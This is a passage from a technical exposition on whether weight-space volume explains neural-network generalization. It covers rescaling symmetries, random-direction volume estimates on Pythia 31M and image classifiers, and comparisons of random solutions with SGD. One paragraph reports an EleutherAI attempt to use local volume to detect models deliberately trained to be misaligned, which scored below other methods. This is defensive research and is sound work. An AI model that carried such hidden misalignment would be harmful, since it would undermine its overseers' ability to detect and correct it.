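This neighbourhood is only part of the function's fibre. In the 784–512–10 network, reordering the hidden units produces up to 512! copies of the neighbourhood. If the copies don't overlap, the volume code length is at least 3,875 bits shorter than the code length from one neighbourhood. This longer code length is an upper limit for the function only under the KL test, because a volume based on training loss can include weight settings that compute other functions.

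### The same function with a different local volume

Suppose the 784–512–10 network has ReLU units. If we double one unit's 785 incoming parameters (784 weights and a bias) and halve its 10 outgoing weights, the function stays the same. Making the same change at every point in the neighbourhood of the original weights gives exactly the neighbourhood of the new weights, because the change preserves each point's function and keeps straight lines straight.

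The new neighbourhood is twice as wide in 785 directions and half as wide in 10, so its volume is 2^(785 − 10) = 2^775 times as large. Under a uniform prior wide enough to contain both neighbourhoods, the code length from local volume falls by 775 bits. Doubling the incoming numbers of all 512 units in this way would lower it by 396,800 bits, still without changing the function. In this case the local volume depends on which weight vector represents the function.

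In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) show that, in general, multiplying n₁ weights by α and dividing the n₂ weights that follow them by α multiplies volumes by α^(n₁ − n₂). They also prove that if nothing limits the size of the weights, the connected region of low loss has infinite volume around every minimum where no layer's weights are all zero. Measuring this whole region instead of a neighbourhood of one weight vector therefore doesn't solve the problem.

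The proof starts with a small box of low-loss settings around the minimum. If n₁ and n₂ differ, rescaling can make the box as large as we like. If they are equal, rescaling keeps the box's volume the same but moves it along a curve, and infinitely many copies fit along that curve without overlapping. Every minimum therefore has infinite volume, so volume can't be used to compare them.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, are more optimistic about neighbourhoods measured along straight lines. They give an example in which rescaling changes the shape of the neighbourhood but not its volume. Under Dinh and colleagues' rule, the volume also stays the same whenever n₁ equals n₂, but these values are far apart for a unit with 785 incoming numbers and 10 outgoing weights.

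A common remedy is to measure each movement relative to the size of the weights, as Fan and colleagues do in their experiments. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that rescaling individual units can still change such measures. A relative measure also uses a different unit of length for each trained network, so the resulting volume is no longer a share of one fixed prior.

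A Gaussian prior makes every volume finite and large weights improbable, so making the weights larger cannot keep increasing the local volume. But equivalent weight vectors still have different local volumes. Suppose the average square of one unit's weights equals the prior's variance, as is typical under the prior, and the neighbourhood is small enough that the prior's density hardly varies within it. Rescaling the unit then changes the code length as follows.

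| Incoming numbers | Outgoing weights | Change due to size of neighbourhood | Change due to prior density | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | Doubled | +775 bits | −403 bits | +372 bits |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubled | Halved | −775 bits | +1,693 bits | +918 bits |

The original scale has the shortest code, and moving away from it in either direction costs hundreds of bits. This dependence on the starting vector disappears only if we add up the prior over the whole fibre. (The learning coefficient λ avoids the problem, since it is the same at all these vectors.)

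Dinh and colleagues trace the difficulty to the argument of Hinton and van Camp, which measures description length by a KL divergence between distributions over weights. That divergence stays the same when we convert both distributions to new coordinates, but the size of a neighbourhood can change completely. Flatness is therefore meaningful only for a particular choice of coordinates, and volume only for a particular prior.

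### Measuring along random directions

Huang and colleagues estimate the volume around a trained network with n weights in three steps:

1. Pick a random direction in weight space.
2. Move in that direction until the loss exceeds the limit, and record the distance r.
3. Repeat for many directions, average r^n, and multiply by the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

The volume estimate used 3,000 directions. It is correct on average for the part of the region that straight lines from the trained weights can reach without leaving it, but a typical estimate is far too small when there are many dimensions.

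Suppose a region in 1,000 dimensions is shaped like a stretched ball, with radius 1 along 500 axes and 100 along the other 500. Its volume is proportional to the product of the radii, so it equals that of a ball with radius 10. But a random direction has a small component along every axis, so the short axes determine where it leaves the region, which is nearly always about 1.4 from the center. A ball of that radius underestimates the region's volume by a factor of about 2^2800, or 2,800 bits. Averaging the estimates from 3,000 directions typically recovers only about 100 of those bits.

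Nearly all of the volume lies in directions so close to the long axes that random sampling practically never finds them. The volume depends on the determinant of the matrix that describes how steeply the loss rises. *Hessian and Basin volume* notes that in practice the estimator follows something closer to the trace, which is the sum of the curvatures along all the axes and is dominated by the steepest directions. The post adds that the true volume is often infinite, in which case the median estimate keeps growing as one samples more directions.

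The error can even reverse a comparison. A ball of radius 2 in 1,000 dimensions has about 2^2300 times less volume than the stretched region, but an estimate from 3,000 random directions would usually make the ball seem larger by about 400 bits. Fan and colleagues also point out that the largest r dominates the average in high dimensions, so one lucky direction can make the smaller of two regions appear larger. They argue that comparisons are still useful when the differences in volume are much larger than the errors. This is reasonable if the regions have similar shapes, but regions of different shapes can have very different errors.

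Overestimates are much less of a concern. The estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so the chance that it is too large by a factor of 10^m or more is at most 1 in 10^m. Scherlis and Belrose can therefore treat it as a lower limit on the local volume, and the code length calculated from it as an upper limit on the true code length.

They improve the estimate by sampling flat directions more often. They multiply each random direction by a matrix that lengthens its components along flat directions and shortens those along steep ones. Then they measure the distance in the new direction and correct for the uneven sampling. This is equivalent to measuring the region in coordinates that make it rounder. The matrix has determinant 1, so changing coordinates preserves the volume. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the best matrix would make the long axes ten times shorter and the short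 axes ten times longer. The region would become a ball of radius 10, so measuring in any direction would give the correct volume.

For a real network, Scherlis and Belrose have to approximate this matrix. Because large overestimates are so unlikely, they can try several approximations and keep the one that gives the largest volume. In a handwritten-digit classifier with 4,810 weights, the full curvature matrix of the KL divergence barely improved the estimate, but using only the diagonal improved it a lot. They found this surprising and could not fully explain it. For large networks, they use the running averages of squared gradients that Adam, a common training method, already stores for each weight.

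### Mistrained networks and falling volumes

Huang and colleagues used their estimator to compare ordinary and poisoned networks trained on photographs of house numbers. Both kinds classified all the training images correctly, but the ordinary networks classified 97.1% of new images correctly, compared with 28.2% for the poisoned networks. The volume around the ordinary solutions was at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than around the poisoned ones, a difference of more than 33,000 bits.

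A small difference in width can produce a ratio this large. Another of their image classifiers has 269,722 weights. In that many dimensions, making a region 9% wider in every direction multiplies its volume by about 10^10000.

Fan and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by adding mislabelled images to the training set. Adding only about 3% noticeably shrank the measured volume, with a few exceptions on CIFAR-10. Scherlis and Belrose found the same pattern using KL divergence. They trained image classifiers with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and the poisoned network had the smaller local volume with or without their correction.

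For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger local volume. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's at around 30,000 steps, when its errors on new images also began to diverge. Scherlis and Belrose think that the poison at first slowed learning, which kept the description short, and that the network later overfitted.

Local volume also fell during the training of Pythia 31M, rapidly at first and then smoothly. One would expect this decline if a network's description grows longer as it learns.

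A network's predictions can improve while its volume shrinks. Fan and colleagues trained networks on arithmetic modulo 97, a task known for *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data long before it predicts new cases well. When they extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed and accuracy on new cases rose sharply, while the volume shrank steadily. Earlier research suggests that such networks end up with a simple rule based on the cyclic structure of the problem. If so, the function became simpler while the region around the weights became smaller. But this region is defined by low training loss, so its volume doesn't directly measure the volume of weight settings that compute the final function.

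EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose did their work, later tested local volume on untrained networks. The group expected larger random weights and extra layers to reduce the volume, because other research had linked both to more complex functions, but found no such effect. In networks trained on modular addition, volume generally fell during training but did not predict which networks would learn well. Networks with ReLU units had similar volumes to those with GELU units, a smoother alternative, but more of the GELU networks grokked.

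In another follow-up, EleutherAI tried using local volume to detect unusual inputs and models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Other methods did better at both. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, the better of two volume-based methods scored 0.57 for unusual inputs, while the best alternative scored 0.76. The group then decided not to continue this line of research. Volume may not help with these tasks, or the estimates may be too inaccurate to show that it does.

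### More bits than the weight file

We can check Scherlis and Belrose's estimate of about 1.2 billion bits for Pythia 31M against the model's size, which they do not do in their paper.

Published counts of Pythia 31M's weights differ. A table on EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* page gives 31 million parameters, while EleutherAI's *pythia-31m* page lists 55.7 million. The larger number seems to include six tables of 2,048 by 2,048 true-or-false values, which control which earlier words each position can use and are not weights. Another copy of the model, ethzanalytics' *pythia-31m (fp32)*, lists 30.5 million, and adding up the layers in its configuration gives 30,494,720 weights.

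The estimate therefore comes to 39.2 bits per weight. The 32-bit weight file in ethzanalytics' *pythia-31m* takes 122 megabytes, or about 976 million bits. EleutherAI's release stores each weight in 16 bits, or about 488 million bits in total. Describing any network in the neighbourhood thus seems to take more than twice as many bits as an exact copy of EleutherAI's 16-bit weights.

The estimate can exceed the file's size because the file and the Gaussian prior correspond to different codes, and the estimate is only an upper limit. The extra bits could come from the prior or from the estimator.

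The prior could add many bits if training made the weights much larger than they were at the start. Under a Gaussian prior, a weight five standard deviations from zero takes 18 more bits to specify than a weight at zero, at any given precision.

By a rough calculation, the prior could account for all 39.2 bits per weight only if the trained weights were typically more than six times as large as draws from it. The calculation assumes that the predictions stay within the tolerance as long as every weight still rounds to the same 16-bit number, so the permitted values form a box inside the neighbourhood. If the trained weights were about as large as typical draws from the prior, the box alone would have a code length of about 13.5 bits per weight, or 410 million bits in total, and the estimate would be too long by nearly 800 million bits.

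The choice of test texts is stronger evidence against the estimator. Scherlis and Belrose measured the KL divergence on 20 texts with a total of 10,926 tokens. Pythia 31M has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, each with its own row of 256 input weights, so the test leaves at least 39,378 rows unused. These rows contain 10.1 million weights, a third of the network, which could take any value without changing the measured divergence.

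An accurate volume measurement would assign no bits to these free weights, so the other two thirds would have to account for all 1.2 billion bits, at nearly 59 bits each. But a random direction changes all the weights together, so the sensitive weights limit how far the free ones can move. The correction based on Adam's averages might help somewhat, since rare tokens have small average gradients, but it cannot show which tokens are missing from these 20 texts.

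The most likely explanation is therefore that the estimator misses most of the local volume, although large weights may add to the total. The documentation for the published code, EleutherAI's *Tyche* (2024), warns that the method can produce "dramatic underestimates of basin size". It also describes a slower replacement, based on sampling, that was still unfinished. Scherlis and Belrose write that they do not know how close their estimates are to the true values.

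### A slope of half the number of weights

The same problem affects how the measured volume changes with the tolerance ε. Scherlis and Belrose repeated their measurements on Pythia 31M with different tolerances for the KL divergence. The volume was roughly proportional to ε^(n/2), where n is the number of weights. They found a similar pattern in the image classifiers for tolerances between 0.00001 and 0.01 nats.

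That would make the learning coefficient λ equal to n/2, its value when no weight is redundant. For Pythia 31M, n/2 is about 15.2 million, so halving the tolerance would add about 15.2 million bits to the code length. Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ to be in the hundreds for other Pythia models.

In one version of their paper, Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the slope comes from the estimator, which hardly responds to very flat directions when it samples only a few, so a loss that rises quadratically in the steep directions will appear to do so in all of them. In a later version, they instead suggest that the KL divergence may have fewer flat directions than the training loss, since it requires the predictions to stay the same, or that the Gaussian prior may hide flat directions by cutting them off.

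The two-weight loss a², whose low-loss region is a strip with λ = 1/2, illustrates the earlier explanation. Along most directions, the distance to the edge of the strip is proportional to √ε, so its square is proportional to ε. Most samples therefore suggest that λ = 1. The correct value comes from the few directions that run almost parallel to the strip and reach the end of the permitted range. At ε = 0.0001, fewer than 1% of directions do so. In a network with thousands of steep directions, a random sample would almost never include a direction that reaches the end of the range.

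The Gaussian prior is a less convincing explanation. It limits how far a flat direction extends, but this limit stays the same as the tolerance shrinks, so it changes the volume without making the slope steeper. Scherlis and Belrose suggest testing the prior's effect by replacing it with a quadratic penalty on the weights in the cost function.

The KL divergence can't explain the full slope for Pythia 31M either. The 10.1 million input weights for unused tokens are also flat directions under the KL test. Without them, the true slope at small tolerances can be at most 10.2 million, a third lower than n/2. Other redundancies could lower it much further.

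The small estimates of λ are not a reliable standard of comparison either. They describe the training loss rather than the KL divergence, and they depend on the sampler's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports many estimates of λ for the same trained model, with only these settings changed. At each of several step sizes, the estimate changed steadily with the logarithm of the strength of the pull towards the starting weights. With very small steps, the sampler may hardly move, which gives an estimate near zero.

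Measuring along random directions tends to make a network seem to have almost no redundancy, while a sampler that moves too little tends to make it seem almost entirely redundant. For a language model such as Pythia 31M, both sets of results would be compatible with a true λ of either several thousand or several million.

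## Whether training finds functions in proportion to their volume

Gradient descent starts from random weights but then changes them to reduce the loss. Volume therefore predicts what a network will learn only if training tends to reach the same functions as random sampling.

The *volume hypothesis* holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that predict new data well take up much more volume than those that don't, and that this is the main reason training finds good solutions. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a forum post, separates two claims. The first, which the counting experiments on small networks tested, is that simple functions fill most of weight space. The second is that training favours functions with large volumes. If training picked fitting functions exactly in proportion to their volume, it would pick one function 1,024 times as often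 as another whose volume code was 10 bits longer.

This prediction can fail even though the code lengths are correct. Suppose a network has one weight, uniform between 0 and 1. Functions A and B both fit the data, but A takes up 1% of the range and B takes up 4%. Their volume code lengths are 6.6 and 4.6 bits, and random guessing finds B four times as often as A. But if the loss slopes down towards A from 80% of the starting points and towards B from the other 20%, gradient descent finds A four times as often as B. Alice can still send either function in its volume code length, because the code doesn't depend on how she found the function.

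### Guessing until the training data fit

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) tested the hypothesis by comparing Guess and Check, the random-guessing procedure from the narrow-teacher theorem, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. The task was to tell two classes of images apart after training on at most 32 images. Guessing and a search method that uses no gradients both did about as well as SGD on new images.

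The training sets had to be small because guessing is slow. If a random network got each label right half the time, independently of the others, fitting 32 labels would take about 4.3 billion guesses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the similar scores to the starting weights. Chiang et al. had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, an unusually wide range for these networks. The outputs are then so large that the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly, and SGD practically stops.

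Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, SGD scored 83.6% on new images and guessing scored 82.8%. With starting weights scaled in the standard way, SGD scored 96.3%, but guessing did no better than before because multiplying all of a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change the class these ReLU networks output.

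Each classifier therefore has the same volume at either scale. SGD gave very different results at the two scales, so it can't have picked classifiers in proportion to volume at both.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fit the 16 images. Further training made nearly all of them more accurate on new images, and they ended up about as accurate as networks trained in the usual way. The better solutions therefore take up only a small share of the volume that fits the data, but SGD moves towards them.

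Widening the networks made SGD more accurate but barely changed the accuracy of guessing. Adding layers made guessing less accurate, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD and the harm from depth comes from the architecture, at least for training sets this small.

In 2021, Mingard and colleagues reported that SGD behaves much like random sampling. Peleg and Hein object that this work relied on an approximation for infinitely wide networks, so the result may not apply to practical ones.

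### Random solutions that beat training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, found that random solutions can generalize better than trained ones. They confined all weights to a box and used a version of the Wang-Landau algorithm to estimate the volume of weight settings with each combination of training loss and test accuracy. At the same training loss, the solutions with the most volume matched or exceeded the test accuracy of networks trained with SGD. On MNIST, their accuracy was about 76%, compared with about 68% for SGD.

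This result supports the claim that most low-loss weight settings, measured by volume, predict well. But it counts against the claim that training finds solutions in proportion to their volume, because if it did, SGD would also have scored about 76%.

Zhang (2022) found a similar result earlier in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, using networks with three or four hidden layers of six or eight units and only 40 training points from the two arms of a spiral. Trained networks classified 71–78% of new points correctly, while typical random solutions with the same training loss scored 83–87%. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 2,000 narrowed the gap from about 12 percentage points to about 10.

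Training and random sampling can also produce different networks when both reach the same accuracy. *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared two small transformers that add numbers modulo 67, one trained in the usual way and one sampled from the region with the most volume. Both answered every test question correctly, and their weight vectors had the same length. But the effective rank of the query matrix, roughly the number of independent directions it uses, was 2.2 in the trained network and 96.8 in the sampled one.

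The researchers then trained both networks to also memorize 500 random examples. Accuracy on the original test questions fell to about 75% for the trained network and 95% for the sampled one. The comparison started from only one network of each kind, but it suggests that training can favour an unusual part of weight space even among settings that give the same answers.

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* offers an explanation from physics. A liquid that cools too quickly can get stuck in a disordered, glassy state. Similarly, gradient methods may reduce the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck in a solution that predicts poorly.

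### Counting networks with binary weights

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflicting results, because guessing had done worse than SGD with at most 32 examples and the favourable results of Yang and colleagues came from larger datasets. To test this, they made their Wang-Landau counts of networks with weights of 1 or −1 for training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images.

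Their base network has 75,958 weights, in one convolutional layer and two fully connected ones. A deeper version adds a second convolutional layer, and a wider version has 128 hidden units instead of 64. They tested all three on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The longest run took 645 hours, or almost four weeks.

The number of networks that fit the training images peaks at one test accuracy and falls steeply on either side, so one chosen at random almost certainly has a test accuracy close to the peak. The table compares the peak accuracy with the average test accuracy for gradient descent on the full training set, also with binary weights.

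| Dataset and network | 30 examples: random / trained | 300 examples: random / trained | 600 examples: random / trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
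| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

Gradient descent beat random solutions in every comparison, but its lead was smaller with 600 examples than with 30. For the base network on MNIST, the lead shrank from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points, but for the deeper network it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. SGD was usually less accurate than gradient descent on the full training set, but it beat random solutions by 6.7 to 11.7 points with 600 examples.

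Whether gradient descent's advantage shrinks also depends on how one measures it. With 30 examples, random solutions for the base network on MNIST made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

Dataset size can't fully explain why the results differ. Yang and colleagues trained on only 250 MNIST images, and their random solutions beat SGD. Pakman and colleagues used 300 images, and their random solutions were 6.5 to 16.6 points behind the trained networks. Zhang used only 40 examples, and the random solutions again did better than the trained networks.

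Network size could be another reason. The MNIST network of Yang and colleagues had 362 weights, while the smallest network of Pakman and colleagues had about 200 times as many. Yang and colleagues also found that the advantage of random solutions faded in a network 1,000 units wide. They compared networks at equal training loss, so more training might have improved the SGD networks. These experiments don't separate the effects of dataset size, network size and training time.

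Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of the bias towards simple functions. How well a weight setting predicts new data depends on the true function, so volume alone can't explain good predictions.

### Larger datasets, smaller volumes

Fan and colleagues found solutions that have small volumes but predict very well. They trained networks on datasets of different sizes, then measured the volume around each solution using the training loss on a small dataset that all the networks fit.

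A network trained on only 60 MNIST images had a far larger volume than one trained on all 60,000, when both volumes were measured on those 60 images. But networks trained on 60 images classified 67.5% of new images correctly, compared with 97.7% for those trained on the full dataset. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10.

Training on the small dataset found the function with the larger volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but that function was the worse one, so a larger volume doesn't always mean a better function.

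This fits the earlier point that, with two-part codes, a crude function with a short code can give the shortest total description of a small dataset, while a larger dataset favours an accurate function with a longer code.

The error bounds don't contradict this finding either. With 60 examples, the standard error bound for a network that fits them all exceeds 100% when the code is longer than about 87 bits, so it guarantees nothing in those cases.

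Among solutions trained on the same dataset, those with larger volumes tended to predict better. Smaller batches produced larger volumes and higher accuracy. So did sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Adding mislabelled images shrank the volume more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones. Fan and colleagues infer that most small-volume solutions predict badly, but a few predict better than any of the large-volume ones. More data helps training find those few because it shrinks the volumes of the other solutions faster.

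For a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the longest distance the weights could move from their trained values was proportional to D^(−0.18), where D is the number of training examples. This held for D from 60 to 60,000. At that rate, ten times as much data adds about 0.6 bits per weight to the code length calculated from local volume.

The swiss roll and arithmetic tasks were exceptions. With enough data, training on these tasks found solutions with smaller volumes than those from still larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many such small regions, which together take up more volume than the few large ones. That would be consistent with the volume hypothesis, but they did not count the regions. They also estimated the volumes with the imprecise random-direction method, and the volumes include any function with a low training loss.

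### Theorems about random solutions

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves that Guess and Check can predict worse than gradient descent in matrix factorization, where a learner has partial information about a matrix and tries to recover it as a product of other matrices. Guess and Check predicts worse as these other matrices get wider, but better as more of them are multiplied together. The theorems cover versions with and without nonlinear activation functions.

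A small example suggests why width and depth have opposite effects. Suppose the first row of a 2-by-2 matrix is 1, 2 and the second row starts with 3. If the matrix has rank one, its second row is a multiple of the first, so the missing entry is 6.

When the learner multiplies two very wide random matrices, each entry of the product is a sum of many independent terms, so the four entries behave almost like independent Gaussian numbers. Even when a guess gets three of them right, the fourth is still random. But a product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so if three of its entries are right, the fourth is likely to be close to 6.

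Experiments on other models disagree about whether width and depth help random solutions.

| Work | Setting | Effect of more width | Effect of more depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Spiral with 40 points | Worse | Better |
| Peleg and Hein | Two classes of images, up to 32 examples | Little change | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Binary weights, 30 to 600 images | Better in five of six comparisons | Better in three, worse in three |
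| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorization | Worse | Better |

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025) prove in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* that, with enough training examples, a random weight setting that fits them has no error. With probability 1, it computes exactly the same function as the teacher, which produces the labels. This requires at least d − k + 1 examples, where d is the number of weights and k is the dimension of the teacher's fibre.

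The proof compares dimensions. Each new example adds an equation that the weights have to satisfy, so the set of wrong settings that still fit loses at least one dimension. After d − k + 1 examples, its dimension is smaller than k. The wrong settings then take up a zero share of the fitting set, just as a line takes up no area in a plane.

The function ax + b has two weights, so d is 2, and only one pair of weights gives the right line, so k is 0. After one example, the pairs that fit form a line in weight space, and all but one of them are wrong. A second example leaves only the right pair, so the theorem's threshold of three examples is one more than necessary here.

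The earlier network has 1,000 hidden units and 101,000 weights, and the target function needs only ten of those units. If the units use tanh, the target's fibre has at least 99,000 dimensions, so 2,001 examples are enough. The narrow-teacher theorem required about 55,600 examples to guarantee an error below 10%. The numbers differ mainly because Yoshida and colleagues assume exact real-valued labels, which can rule out far more weight settings than yes-or-no labels can.

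The theorem also assumes that the labels contain no noise, that the network can compute the teacher's function, and that the inputs come from a continuous distribution. The weights must lie in a bounded region, and the network must be analytic, which allows tanh but excludes ReLU.

In practice, training reaches only an approximate fit. Yoshida and colleagues prove that for weights within a small distance ε of an exact fit, the error is at most proportional to ε², and that this bound fails with probability at most proportional to ε. They don't give the constant in that probability, and that constant could be large enough to matter at any practical precision.

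Yoshida and colleagues tested the theorem by randomly guessing the weights of small linear networks, and the results agreed with it. Guessing was too slow for a convolutional network on MNIST, so they used 2,000 networks trained with Adam. Those results also agreed with their estimated threshold, and a gradient-free search gave similar results. But substituting Adam for random guessing assumes that the two find similar solutions, so the MNIST experiment is only weak evidence that they do.
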